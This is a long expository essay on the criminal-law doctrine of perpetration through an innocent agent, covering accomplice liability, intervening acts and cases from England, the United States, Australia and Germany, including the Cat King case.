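# Perpetration through an innocent agent and when giving advice becomes doing harm

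## Who counts as having done the harm

Perpetration through an innocent agent means committing a crime through another person, who carries out the harmful act but is not guilty of it. That person may be a child, insane, acting under threat, or simply deceived. *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example. A man asks a courier to deliver a parcel, which he says is a birthday present. The parcel contains a bomb, which kills the recipient, as the man hoped. The courier has committed no crime, and the man is guilty of murder as the killer, not as someone who helped a killer. Common-law courts were reasoning this way by R v Michael (1840), in which a mother gave a nurse poison for her child and said it was medicine. German courts reach similar results by asking who had control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*).

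The doctrine is an exception to the ordinary rules about who is responsible when several people took part in a crime, and it is hard to understand without knowing those rules.

### Principals and accessories

Most serious crimes require a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). The guilty act is the prohibited conduct, along with any circumstances and consequences included in the crime's definition. The guilty mind is the intention, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires. A person who supplies both is the principal. An accessory, or accomplice in American usage, helps or encourages a crime that the principal commits. If one man threatens a victim with a knife and takes his money while another keeps watch, only the first does what the definition of robbery describes, but both are guilty of robbery. The Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 makes anyone who aids, abets,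 counsels or procures an offence liable to the same trial and punishment as a principal, and American federal law has a similar provision. There is no separate crime of complicity. Complicity is a way of becoming liable for a crime that somebody else committed (Bazargan-Forward, *Complicity*, 2017).

An accomplice's help can be very slight. The Law Commission imagines a murderer who already has a kitchen knife and means to use it. An acquaintance who also wants the victim dead gives him an identical knife, and he happens to use that one. The acquaintance is guilty of murder, even though the gift made no difference to the victim. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, is among the critics who find it hard to justify convicting someone of the whole crime for such trivial help.

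Lawyers call the accessory's liability derivative, because it depends on the principal's crime. It differs from vicarious liability, where a person answers for someone else merely because of their relationship, such as parent and child. The accessory has done something wrong herself, but the court convicts her for another person's act. At common law this dependence was strict. Capps (2024), in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's maxim that an accessory could not be guilty of a higher crime than the principal, and notes that courts would not try an accessory until they had convicted the principal.

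Modern courts have loosened this rule. Suppose a woman hires a man to beat up her enemy. She knows, but he doesn't, that the enemy has a medical condition that will make a punch fatal. He is guilty of manslaughter at most. Many American courts would now convict her of murder because they judge her by her own state of mind, and the House of Lords opened the way to the same result in England in R v Howe (1987). Her liability is still derivative as to the act, since the court treats the hired man's punch as if she had thrown it. Capps would abolish that too and judge people only by what they did and thought, a step no American jurisdiction has taken.

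### The free and informed act

The usual reason for treating the woman who hires an attacker as complicit in the injury, rather than as its cause, comes from H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*, the standard philosophical treatment of the subject. On their account, when a second person freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits a situation that a first person created, the second person's act normally relieves the first of responsibility for the result. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critical study of the rule, describes how the English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams adopted it in 1989 and spelled out its conditions. The later actor must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind and fully aware of what he is doing, and must not be acting under intimidation or other pressure that the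 earlier person's conduct produced.

Sanford Kadish used the same rule about causes in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) to explain why the law needs separate rules for accessories. Capps illustrates the point with a stolen wallet in *Accomplice Liability* (2020). If Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, he has stolen it, although he never touches it. If Alice pays Peter to take the wallet, his voluntary act comes between her payment and Violet's loss. On Kadish's account, Alice has therefore not committed theft herself and can be guilty only of Peter's theft. The law of complicity exists to make people like Alice liable, because they would not be liable under the rule about causes alone.

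This rests on Kadish's distinction between causing and influencing. For Kadish, a cause makes its effect happen, while an influence on a person only makes a choice more likely, since the person could always have chosen differently. Bazargan-Forward thinks this distinction depends on the untenable idea that free choices are uncaused, and he offers two cases against it. In one, I ask a friend to kill my enemy, estimating a 60 percent chance that he will, and he does. In the other, I build a machine that works 60 percent of the time, and it kills my enemy. Bazargan-Forward argues that my liability should rest on the same basis in both cases.

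That seems right about my own guilt, but it is a weaker objection to the rule than it first appears. Williams had already conceded that his doctrine was not "a scientific theory about the universe", and that the study of human behaviour can treat it as having causes. He was defending the practice of holding the last free chooser answerable, and we can keep that practice without the metaphysics because we can still blame the friend but not the machine. The practice also has some support in how people ordinarily think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology and finds that the weight Hart and Honoré gave to choice is empirically well founded.

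The decided cases are more of a problem. When a police officer shoots at a gunman and kills a hostage the gunman is using as a shield, the officer's shot is deliberate, but courts have still attributed the death to the gunman. In R v Wallace, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who after many months of incurable suffering asked for euthanasia in Belgium and lawfully received it. Although his decision was carefully considered, the Court of Appeal held that a jury could find that she had caused his death. The jury did not convict her of murder. *Novus Actus and Beyond* proposes to handle such cases using the work of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who asked how strongly the first person had pushed the second to act and how predictable the reaction was. It also matters whether the first person intended the reaction. These factors all come in degrees, so an act can be attributed to two people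 at once.

The rule is probably best treated as a strong presumption. A free and informed act usually ends the causal responsibility of those who acted earlier. Anyone who claims an exception has to show that the person who acted lacked some freedom or information, or was pushed unusually hard.

### When the person who acts is not guilty

Derivative liability fails when there is no guilty principal. The Law Commission describes a man who gives a loaded gun to a nine-year-old, knowing that the child wants to hurt someone. In England a child under ten cannot commit a crime. Another man asks a friend to fetch something from a house and falsely says that the owner has agreed. A third threatens to cut off a child's fingers unless the child's parent steals something. The nine-year-old, the friend and the parent have committed no offence, so strictly the men who used them cannot be accessories to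 one. These men most obviously deserve conviction, but they would escape it because their helpers were innocent.

Innocent agency closes the gap by treating the instigator as the principal. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stressed that the doctrine makes the instigator the perpetrator, not an accessory to something that was not a crime. This closely fits the free and informed act rule. The child is too young, the friend does not know the facts, and the parent is under pressure, so each case lacks one of Williams's conditions for a break in the chain, and the instigator remains the cause of what happens.

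The doctrine of innocent agency may add nothing to ordinary causation. Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense Innocent Agency and Causation*, answered Williams by arguing that the existing law of complicity needed no such supplement; Williams saw no need to choose between innocent agency and causation. The dispute hardly matters for the parcel bomb, but it does for crimes that seem to require a particular person or body. A bachelor who persuades a married man that his wife is dead, and so leads him to remarry, can hardly be guilty of bigamy as a principal, because only a married person can commit it. In R v Cogan and Leak (1976), the Court of Appeal upheld a husband's conviction for the rape of his wife by another man, who had believed that she consented. Williams thought it a "violent wrench of the English language" to call the husband the rapist. The court also had a second ground, that the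 husband had procured the act, which supports the conviction but makes him an accessory without a guilty principal. Killing and injuring raise no such difficulty, because anyone can cause death or injury through another person's actions.

As the Law Commission states the doctrine, the instigator must intentionally cause the innocent agent to do the act, so the agent's ignorance is not enough. A pharmacist who misreads a label and tells a customer the wrong dose has also caused an ignorant person to do harm, but she has not used the customer to commit murder. If she has committed any crime, it is one based on her own carelessness.

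### Doing harm and enabling it

To enable harm is to make it possible or easier for someone else to do harm by their own choice. The difference between enabling and doing is partly a moral one, about whose act it was, but it also changes the mental state a court must find. Someone who recklessly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter, but someone who recklessly makes it easier for another person to commit a crime is generally not guilty of that crime, because an accessory has to intend to help. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) begins from this puzzle.

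In his main example, a bedridden employee needs some papers from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a man he knows is a career burglar. He knows the burglar may come back for the money, and later the burglar does. The employee took a bad risk with someone else's property, but he is not an accomplice to the burglary because he did not intend it. In People v. Beeman (1984), the defendant had told two men about the layout and contents of his sister-in-law's house, which they then burgled. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough if he knew what they were planning. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that he must also have meant to help or encourage them.

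Courts differ on what an accessory must know or intend. In Washington State, knowledge is enough. English law used to require even less. In 2007 the Law Commission thought a shop assistant might be guilty of assault for selling a baseball bat to a customer he believed would probably attack someone with it. The UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2016) reports that since R v Jogee (2016), an English accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime.

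Kadish considers three justifications for requiring intention. The requirement keeps the accessory's blame level with the principal's, spares people from worrying in their lawful dealings about what others might do with their help, and reflects an individualist ethic on which other people's conduct is in general not one's own responsibility. He finds that a carefully limited crime of reckless complicity could be compatible with the first two justifications but not the third. He takes the third to be the real reason for the rule, but doubts that it is a good one. That doubt matters to anyone who gives out information for a living, because the combination and the floor plan were both accurate, and the loss came from what other people decided to do with them.

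### The carer and the adviser

Suppose that a carer looks after an elderly man at home and gives him a strong painkiller. She asks an adviser about the dose. She acts after hearing the answer, and the patient comes to serious harm. The exchange might have gone in any of these ways:

1. The adviser wants the patient harmed and lies. He names a dangerous dose and calls it safe, and the carer believes him.
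2. The adviser wants the patient harmed but says only true things. He tells her that many patients take this dose and that doctors often leave pain undertreated. He leaves out that those patients had built up a tolerance, which this man has not.
3. The adviser wants the patient harmed and hides nothing about the drug. The carer knows that the dose is dangerous and does not want to give it. He works on her for weeks, playing on her exhaustion and guilt, until she gives in.
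4. The carer herself wants the patient harmed. She asks what dose would be dangerous, and the adviser, who has no such wish, answers plainly and correctly.

The carer does the same thing in every case. Lying to her is like sending the parcel bomb, and answering her plainly is like giving someone the combination of the safe. If the adviser told her only selected truths, it is unclear whether she was informed, because nothing she heard was false but she still did not know what she was doing. If the adviser pressured her, it is unclear whether she was free, because nobody threatened her and she could have put the bottle down. If the adviser answered plainly, it also matters how much the adviser knew or guessed about the person asking, which may be hard to establish.

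The adviser may be an AI system. Some designers have hoped to make AI safe by building systems that only answer, but a reader may still measure out a medicine because of what such a system wrote. Capps's thief acted through a drone, and the theft was clearly his in law because the drone made no choice. When an AI system gives the advice, a human being carries out the act, so the reader's choice has to be examined. A court can also ask what a human poisoner intended by calling the poison medicine, but it is much less clear what would have to be true of a program, or of the company that trained it, for the same question to have an answer.

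## The deceived nurse: R v Michael and the common-law rule

The defendant in R v Michael (1840) was Catherine Michael, whose nine-month-old son George lived with a nurse, Sarah Stephens. According to LexPlug's brief of the case, Michael wanted George to die. She gave Stephens about an ounce of laudanum, an opium tincture that can easily kill an infant, and told her it was medicine and to give him a teaspoonful every night. Stephens thought he needed no medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Her own five-year-old son later found it and gave George a dose, which killed him.

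The court held that Michael had caused her son's death and was guilty of murder, treating the five-year-old's act as hers in law. Her defence, as Legum's *R. v. Michael* summarises it, was that the other child had caused the death and she had not. The argument had some force, because the only person she had asked to give the laudanum had not given it, and nobody had asked the five-year-old to do anything.

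The free and informed act rule explains why. Between the delivery of the bottle and the death, nobody who knew what was in it made any decision about it. Stephens decided not to use the laudanum, but she thought it was a medicine the baby did not need, so she left it where a child could get it. Her son was too young to be responsible and knew no more than she did.

If Stephens had recognised the laudanum and given it to the baby anyway, she would have been the murderer and Michael her accessory, even though Michael's own actions would have been the same. In the High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), Kirby J quotes an account that finds this distinction in a direction to an English jury in 1633. Under that direction, someone who sent poison through another person was an accessory if the go-between knew what it was, and the actual killer if the go-between did not.

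Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, describes two similar, older poisonings. In 1575 a court convicted Saunders of murder after he gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate only a little and gave the rest to their child, who died. In 1665 a woman gave her daughter a powder for her estranged husband's cold, and another daughter gave it to him. The court convicted the mother as a principal in the murder and found no fault in the daughters. Saunders had not meant the apple for his child, just as Michael had not meant the bottle for the nurse's son, but the poison's unplanned route was no defence for either of them.

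### Instruments and agents

The rule that grew out of these cases has three elements. The defendant must bring about the harmful conduct, the person who carries it out must not be guilty of the crime, and the defendant must have the guilty mind that the crime requires.

Gibbs J, an Australian judge, gave the usual account of the agent's innocence in White v Ridley (1978). Some agents lack criminal responsibility because they are insane or too young to know what they are doing. Others are adults of sound mind who do not know the true facts and think they are acting lawfully. The nurse's son was in the first group, though he did not know the facts either. It is less certain, at least in England, whether people who act under threat are innocent agents. Textbooks usually include them, but Alldridge points out that none of the judges in the House of Lords adopted this view when counsel argued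 for it in R v Howe (1987).

The word "agent" has caused confusion. In commercial law an agent has authority to act for somebody else, and the nurse's son had no authority from anyone. In Pinkstone, McHugh and Gummow JJ therefore preferred "instrument", a term they traced to an 1803 treatise. But "instrument" can mislead too. An American textbook chapter, *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability*, compares a deceived helper to a marionette and to a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch the neighbour's newspaper. The people in the decided cases usually made their own decisions throughout, as a dispute over second-hand farm equipment shows.

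### A buyer, a courier and the police

According to the judgment in *Victor Ray McAlevy v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, published by FindLaw, Victor McAlevy offered to sell farm equipment to his former employer, Daniel Swain, in the spring of 2002. The equipment stood in the open on a farm in Henry County and belonged to one of McAlevy's relatives. McAlevy had no right to sell it, but he said his uncle had told him he could get rid of it. Swain looked at the tillers, plow, harrow and tools, picked out what he wanted and agreed to pay about $400. When Swain phoned to arrange collection, McAlevy said he had to be in Roanoke and told him to go ahead, so Swain collected the equipment without him.

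Larceny requires the thief to carry the goods off, but McAlevy had Swain carry everything, and Swain did not intend to steal. The trial judge convicted McAlevy because he "authored this, he directed it, he caused it". The Virginia Court of Appeals affirmed the conviction in 2004 because it saw no legal difference between what McAlevy had done and moving the equipment off the farm himself before selling it. The Supreme Court of Virginia agreed in 2005.

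Swain inspected the goods, settled a price, chose the pieces and drove to the farm when it suited him. McAlevy controlled only Swain's belief about who had agreed to the sale, but that was enough for perpetration through an innocent agent.

A few American courts had reached the opposite result on similar facts. In 1942 the Supreme Court of Louisiana refused to treat such a seller as the thief, because the buyer had taken the property on his own account, not as the seller's representative. The same court said in 1979 that it no longer found that decision persuasive. The 1942 court read the word "agent" too literally, since the five-year-old in Michael was not acting on the mother's behalf either.

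However, it matters whether the person who acts knows what is going on. In Pinkstone, a man in Sydney handed an airline a box containing 725 grams of methylamphetamine, addressed to Perth. Police officers in Perth dressed as airline staff, and one gave the box to the man who came to collect it. McHugh and Gummow JJ held that the officer's act was not the sender's, although it was what the sender had wanted. They still upheld the sender's conviction, because the statute counted sending a drug as supplying it, and the airline, which did not know about the drug, had flown the box to Perth as his innocent instrument.

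The officer seems to fall outside the rule because he believed, correctly, that he was handling drugs and chose to hand them over, whereas Swain's purpose depended on a lie. Having a purpose of his own does not distinguish the officer, because Swain had one too. Most of the Virginia cases fit this explanation. In Bailey v. Commonwealth (1985), a man set up a confrontation between the police and someone he had been quarrelling with, and the police shot his opponent dead. The state's Supreme Court treated the officers as his innocent agents and upheld his conviction for manslaughter. Collins, an earlier decision of the same court, is harder to accept. It treated an undercover policewoman as the innocent agent of an alleged panderer for whom she had collected fees, although she presumably knew what the money was for.

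White v Ridley concerned a sender who changed his mind. The defendant arranged to send a box with cannabis hidden inside from Singapore to Australia by air. After he arrived in Australia, he began to suspect that the authorities were watching him. He tried to stop the airline from dispatching the box, but it came anyway, and the High Court upheld his conviction for importing the drug. According to Kirby J's later summary, the majority asked whether he had done everything reasonably necessary to stop the importation.

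This is a demanding test, but it follows from how he chose to commit the crime. A hired criminal who hears that his employer has lost interest can decide whether to continue. An airline that does not know what it is carrying has no such reason to reconsider, though the sender could have given it one by saying what was in the box.

### Three statutory formulas

Legislatures have since put the rule into statutes, and the differences in wording affect who is guilty.

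American federal law uses the language of causing, and Lanham's *Accomplices, Principals and Causation* shows how the federal courts arrived at it. In Nigro v. U.S. (1941), a doctor had written 500 morphine prescriptions over two years for a single addict, who took them to various pharmacies. If the doctor could be guilty only as an accessory to a guilty pharmacist, his guilt would depend on whether the pharmacist the addict chose was guilty. The court rejected that result and convicted him of selling the drug.

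In U.S. v. Giles (1937), a bank teller hid shortages in his cash by holding back deposit slips, which led the bookkeeper to make false entries in good faith. A court of appeals thought the teller had not caused the entries because he had never directed anyone to make them. The Supreme Court disagreed and restored his conviction. Since the teller had given the bookkeeper no false figures, the case shows that a person can cause another's innocent act by withholding information.

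Congress wrote this approach into section 2(b) of Title 18 of the United States Code in 1948 and revised it in 1951. Anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence "if directly performed by him or another" is punishable as a principal. The words "or another", which Congress added in the revision, mean that a defendant can be guilty of an offence he could not have committed alone. In U.S. v. Lester, two private citizens had conspired to have a man they knew to be innocent arrested and convicted. The charge required someone to act "under colour of law", which only the police officers involved could do, and they had been acquitted. The court upheld the citizens' convictions because they had caused the prohibited act.

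The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, makes a person accountable under section 2.06(2)(a) for conduct that he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in. He must act with the culpability the offence requires. For murder, this usually means intention or knowledge. If the offence requires only recklessness, being reckless about what the innocent person will do appears to be enough. The Law Commission's account of the English rule is narrower because it requires the defendant to bring about the agent's act intentionally.

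Section 11.3 of the Australian Criminal Code applies to a person who "procures" the conduct of another and has the required fault for every element of the offence. The Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, *11.3 Innocent agency*, takes procuring to mean intentionally bringing the conduct about. In its example, a passenger who secretly adds alcohol to the driver's glass has procured the offence of drunk driving, whereas one who openly keeps buying him drinks is helping him to commit an offence that he chooses to commit. The guide also uses *Michael* as its main example of section 11.3, which is a little awkward because the mother had not tried to bring about anything that the five-year-old did.

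The Australian section also applies only if the conduct would have been an offence had the procurer engaged in it himself, a limit the American federal statute lacks. Suppose an outsider uses threats to make a federal official abuse his office. The outsider is not guilty of abuse of office under section 11.3, because only officials can commit that offence. On the reasoning in Lester, an American court could convict the outsider.

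### Offences that cannot be committed through another

Some offences, such as bigamy, are defined by what a particular person does. R v Cogan and Leak (1976) is the leading English case on whether someone can commit such an offence through an innocent agent.

Leak and his friend Cogan had been drinking when Leak told his wife that Cogan would have sex with her. Leak had intercourse with her first and then watched while Cogan did the same. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, she sobbed throughout. The jury convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it. Shortly before the appeal, the House of Lords decided in *DPP v Morgan* (1975) that a man who genuinely believed the woman was consenting was not guilty of rape, even if his belief was unreasonable. Cogan had held such a belief, so his conviction was quashed. Leak then argued that he could not have abetted a rape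 that nobody had committed.

The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. In the court's view, the wife had been raped because she had not consented, whatever Cogan believed. Leak knew that she was not consenting and had persuaded Cogan to have intercourse with her. *Regina v Cogan and Another* quotes the court's description of Leak as "using him [Cogan] as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

The judges also said that the prosecution could have charged Leak as the principal. This was a bolder claim, because in 1975 a husband could not in law rape his wife while they lived together. The law presumed from the marriage that she consented. The court answered that this presumption covered intercourse with her husband, but not with a friend he had procured.

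Alldridge thinks only the ruling on procuring was necessary to the decision, and the remarks about innocent agency were a mistake. To charge Leak as the principal, prosecutors would have had to allege that he had intercourse with his wife without her consent. But it was Cogan who had done so, and under the law of the time it would not have been a crime for Leak to do the same. If a person could commit rape in this way, a woman could also commit it, although the offence then applied only to men.

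Lawyers call offences of this kind "nonproxyable", and perjury is the standard example. Suppose a man deceives a witness into honestly giving false evidence under oath. The witness has not committed perjury, because she believed what she said. The man never took an oath or gave evidence, so it sounds wrong to say that he committed perjury through her. Lanham adds the case of someone who forces a prisoner to break out of jail. It would be odd to say that this person escaped, even though he caused the escape.

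When Lanham wrote in 1980, academic writers were divided over cases like Leak's. Some accepted that Leak had acted through an innocent agent. Others thought intercourse was too personal to commit through an agent and would have convicted him of abetting the prohibited act. A third group, including Williams, thought neither route was open and regretted that such a man had to go free. Lanham argued that Leak was guilty because he had caused the prohibited act.

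Later changes in the law have removed much of the difficulty on these facts. The House of Lords' *R v R* (1991) held that a husband can be guilty of raping his wife. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 superseded *Morgan*, as Wikipedia's *DPP v Morgan* notes, and a man in Cogan's position now needs a reasonable belief in consent. But the problem remains for other offences, and courts have kept using the Court of Appeal's *R v Cogan* (1975). In *Howe*, the House of Lords had to decide whether someone who forces another person to kill can be guilty of murder if the killer has a defence of duress. One judge thought that *Cogan* seemed "to dispose of the matter".

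In Australia, by contrast, the Attorney-General's Department reads section 11.3 as implicitly rejecting the decision, because a husband with a personal immunity could not have committed the offence by doing the act himself. The department's guide also notes that redrafting the offence would be simpler. If a statute defines rape as causing sexual penetration without consent, a person can commit it through someone else without any special doctrine.

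### Agency, causation or fiction

Williams and Alldridge debated the basis of the doctrine in Criminal Law Forum between 1990 and 1992. Alldridge began with its history, arguing that the courts invented a principal because they needed one. There could be no accessory without a guilty principal, so a judge faced with a poisoner and an ignorant helper had to treat the poisoner as the principal or let him go. On Alldridge's account, prosecutors have used the doctrine ever since when nothing else would work.

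Alldridge was worried about legality, the principle that courts may punish only conduct that clearly falls within a defined crime. A court that says one man did what another man did is bending the definition to reach a defendant who obviously deserves punishment. Alldridge preferred to change the law of accessories. He distinguished the wrongfulness of an act from the blame of the person who does it, and argued that a person can be an accessory to a wrongful act even if whoever did it is blameless. Cogan's mistake excused only Cogan. It did not make the act permissible, and Leak's wife could lawfully have used force to resist him. Leak could therefore be guilty as an accessory to that wrong, without the court pretending that he had done it himself.

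In his reply, Williams accepted that the doctrine applies only where a court can properly regard the agent's act as the instigator's own. He thought ordinary causation rules could deal with other cases. Alldridge answered that Williams's examples of unwitting poisoners relied on an unorthodox view of how a person's act relates to his state of mind. He also rejected an argument based on the rule that English prosecutors may charge an accessory as if he were the perpetrator, because that rule concerns charging and someone must still have committed the crime. He objected too that the draft Criminal Code for England and Wales stretched words far beyond their natural meaning in its version of innocent agency.

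Each of them was probably right about a different sort of crime. Alldridge's solution fits Leak, who did procure what Cogan did, better than it fits Michael. She had no dealings with the nurse's son, so it is strained to say that she helped, encouraged or procured him. It is much more natural to say, without any fiction, that she killed her baby by sending disguised poison into the house where he lived. For crimes that consist in causing a result, the doctrine mostly restates the ordinary rules of causation.

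For crimes that consist in personal conduct, a court that calls the instigator the principal is relying on a fiction. Lanham would avoid the fiction by asking in every case whether the defendant caused the prohibited act. But prohibiting an act is different from prohibiting causing it, and Alldridge's point about legality is an objection to a court that substitutes one prohibition for the other. The objection is much weaker where a legislature has made the change itself, as Congress did in section 2(b).

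### The semi-innocent agent

The helpers so far have been guilty of nothing, but Alldridge uses *Oliver Twist* to introduce a harder case. Fagin sends out boys below the age of criminal responsibility to steal handkerchiefs, and they are ordinary innocent agents. He also accuses Nancy to her companion, Bill Sikes, in a way that provokes Sikes into a violent rage, and Sikes kills her. Like Othello after Iago's lies, Sikes is plainly not innocent. But if his loss of control reduces his crime to manslaughter, and Fagin wanted Nancy dead, then Fagin is guiltier than Sikes even though he only talked. Alldridge calls this semi-innocent agency.

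The carer and the adviser can be in the same position. Suppose the carer is angry with her patient, and the adviser tells her that a certain dose will make him sick for a day. She gives it to him, and it kills him, as the adviser knew it would. She meant to hurt the patient, so she may be guilty of manslaughter, but she is not guilty of murder because she had no idea that he might die or be seriously hurt.

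The adviser would also escape a murder conviction under the old rule that an accessory's crime could not be more serious than the principal's. The Court of Appeal applied that rule in R v Richards (1974), but the House of Lords later undermined it in Howe. Treating the adviser as a principal avoids the problem. The carer knew about the sickness but not the death, so her choice can make her answerable for the sickness without relieving the adviser of responsibility for the death. A court therefore has to ask what the person knew about the particular harm that followed.

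Lanham discusses an older example, in which one man forces another to give false evidence at a capital trial and the court executes the accused. The witness may be guilty of perjury, but judges have been reluctant to call a perjurer a murderer. If the witness is not a murderer, the first man has not assisted one, and the witness is not innocent enough to be an innocent agent. The eighteenth-century writer William Hawkins said that the man who compelled the testimony had killed the accused. That answer rests on causation and does not require deciding how guilty the witness was.

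The statutes also differ on whether the direct actor must be innocent. The Model Penal Code refers to an innocent or irresponsible person, and it is debatable whether the angry carer is one. Neither section 2(b) nor the text of section 11.3 mentions innocence. According to the Australian guide, prosecutors need not prove it under section 11.3, despite that section's heading. German courts go further. In exceptional cases, they treat the person behind the act as a perpetrator even though the direct actor is fully guilty of the same crime.

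## The Cat King case and control over a guilty person

Section 25(1) of the German *Criminal Code* (1998) punishes as an offender anyone who commits an offence "themselves or through another". It does not define when a person acts through another. Koch (2008) writes in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB* that the legislature deliberately left this open, so courts and professors have had to work it out.

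German courts need the rule less often than English courts do. Under section 26 of the code, an accessory who induces someone else to commit an unlawful act is an abettor and incurs the same penalty as the offender. The other person must act intentionally and unlawfully but need not be guilty, so in principle a man can abet an insane neighbour whom he talks into smashing a window. Under the old common law, the neighbour would have committed no crime, so the man could not have been an accessory.

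Abetting does not cover cases where the direct actor does not intend the harm. Koch's example is a doctor who, much like Catherine Michael, gives a nurse poison and calls it a painkiller. The nurse does not intend to kill the patient she injects, so there is no intentional killing for the doctor to abet. He is guilty because he has killed the patient through her.

### What the person behind must control

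The usual German test for perpetration is control over the act. According to Claus Roxin, its best-known theorist, the perpetrator is whoever controls the course of events. Someone who never touches the victim can do this by coercing the direct actor, exploiting the direct actor's error, or commanding an organisation that will carry out the order.

Control through coercion requires that the direct actor lack freedom. The clearest case is a threat so serious that the law excuses the person who gives in to it. Section 35 of the code excuses someone who acts to avert a danger to their own life, limb or liberty, or to that of a relative or another person close to them. A man who makes a woman burn down a shop by threatening to kill her son therefore commits arson through her.

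Control through error requires that the person being used lacks some knowledge. The nurse was ignorant of a fact, but a mistake about the law can also be enough. In another of Koch's examples, a professor of criminal law cannot mark his exam scripts because of a neighbour's noisy child. He falsely tells the father that parents still have a legal right to beat their children. The father beats the child and knows what he is doing. Because he could reasonably rely on a professor of criminal law, his mistake about the law was unavoidable, and he acts without guilt under section 17. The professor has therefore injured the child through him.

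Koch also thinks an informant can imprison an innocent man through a police officer by lying to the officer about the grounds for an arrest. He does not think the same of a witness whose lies lead a court to convict, although most German writers do. A criminal court must establish the truth for itself, and in Koch's view the witness influences the judges without controlling them. If he is right, it is harder to use someone as an instrument when their job is to check what they are told.

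Control through an organisation is possible even when the direct actor acts freely and knows what he is doing, because it depends on someone else being ready to do the job if he refuses.

Many lies that lead to a crime give the liar no control over it. Hefendehl (2023), in *Täterschaftliche Tatbegehung (Teil 3)*, describes a man who falsely tells a husband that his wife is having an affair, so that the husband beats up the supposed lover. The lie gave the husband his reason, but he knew that he was beating someone and that this was a crime. Most German writers, including Roxin, agree that the liar is only an abettor. They disagree about lies that conceal how bad the harm will be, such as the one told to the angry carer who thought the dose would only make her patient sick. Roxin would treat that liar as a perpetrator. Hefendehl reports that most writers disagree with Roxin, while Koch reported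 fifteen years earlier that most agreed with him.

### The policeman's delusion

The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, decided the Cat King case on 15 September 1988. Kretschmer's *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)* (2020) reprints the facts from the judgment.

A woman, H, and a man, P, lived with an impressionable policeman, R, in what the judgment describes as a "neurotic web of relationships". R loved H. She and P first persuaded him that pimps and gangsters were threatening her, and pushed him into the role of her protector. They then used acting tricks, pretended hypnosis and clairvoyance, and mystical rituals to make him believe in the Cat King, a being that had embodied evil for thousands of years and now threatened the world. R came to think he was called to fight it alongside them. On their orders he underwent tests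 of courage, was baptised as a Catholic and swore eternal loyalty to H. At first, H and P did all this for their own amusement.

In mid-1986, H learned that a former boyfriend had married. Out of hatred and jealousy, she decided to have R kill the man's wife, and P went along because he wanted to be rid of a rival. H told R that the Cat King demanded the woman as a human sacrifice for R's many mistakes. She said that if he did not kill the woman within a short time, he would have to leave H, and the Cat King would destroy millions of people.

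R recognised that this would be murder. He cited the fifth commandment and looked for a way out, but H and P told him that the ban on killing did not apply to them, because they had a divine mission to save humanity. H made him swear by Jesus to kill, and warned him that breaking the oath would damn his soul for ever. Late on 30 July, R went to the woman's flower shop, pretended to want roses, and stabbed her from behind in the neck, face and body with a knife that P had given him. He fled when others came to help her. He expected her to die, but she survived.

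The trial court sentenced H and P to life imprisonment for attempted murder. It sentenced R to nine years and ordered his confinement in a psychiatric hospital.

R believed he was saving millions of lives. German law permits some otherwise criminal acts in an emergency, but it never permits killing an innocent person to save others, however many. Stabbing the florist would therefore have been unlawful even if the Cat King had existed. So R's decisive mistake was about the law, and such a mistake removes guilt only if it was unavoidable. In an extract from the judgment published by TU Dresden, the court says that R, as a police officer, could have recognised the truth despite his delusions if he had searched his conscience and asked someone he trusted, such as a clergyman.

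R had no other excuse. According to FU Berlin's *Katzenkönig-Fall (BGHSt. 35, 347)*, the psychological experts found that he had a profoundly disturbed personality but was still responsible in law. The excuse of duress failed because R did not fear for himself or for anyone close to him. H had convinced him that he had already lived several times and that his soul would return.

### The perpetrator behind the perpetrator

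The court held that H and P had themselves tried to kill the florist, through R, although the obvious result was that R had tried to kill her and they had abetted him. German lawyers call someone in H and P's position the perpetrator behind the perpetrator (*Täter hinter dem Täter*).

The court began from cases like that of the professor and the father, where everyone agrees that the liar is a perpetrator. A person who makes an avoidable mistake of law is just as unaware, when he acts, that he is doing wrong. He could have known better, but in the court's view this need not reduce the liar's control over him. Whether the liar has control depends on the kind and extent of the mistake and on how intensively the liar has worked on the other person. H and P had deliberately created R's delusion and used it to set off and steer the attack, so R was their instrument even though he was himself guilty.

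Opponents of the decision rely on what they call the responsibility principle, that a person who is fully responsible for a crime cannot be someone else's instrument in committing it. According to Küpper, in *Der Täter hinter dem Täter*, the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel thought the idea of a perpetrator behind a perpetrator made no sense. Kretschmer defends the principle by contrasting R with a partner in a joint crime. Partners can share control because they are equals, but in perpetration through another, one person is supposed to dominate the other, so control passes from the direct actor to the person behind. On this view, a court that convicts R as a responsible man cannot also treat him as an unfree tool.

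Kretschmer also objects that the court's test makes the law unpredictable because it depends on all the circumstances of each case. Universität Tübingen's *Examinatorium Strafrecht* (2025) records a related worry, that any mistake by a responsible person could turn whoever was behind it into a perpetrator. Opponents add that the court did not need to take this risk, because an abettor faces the same penalty.

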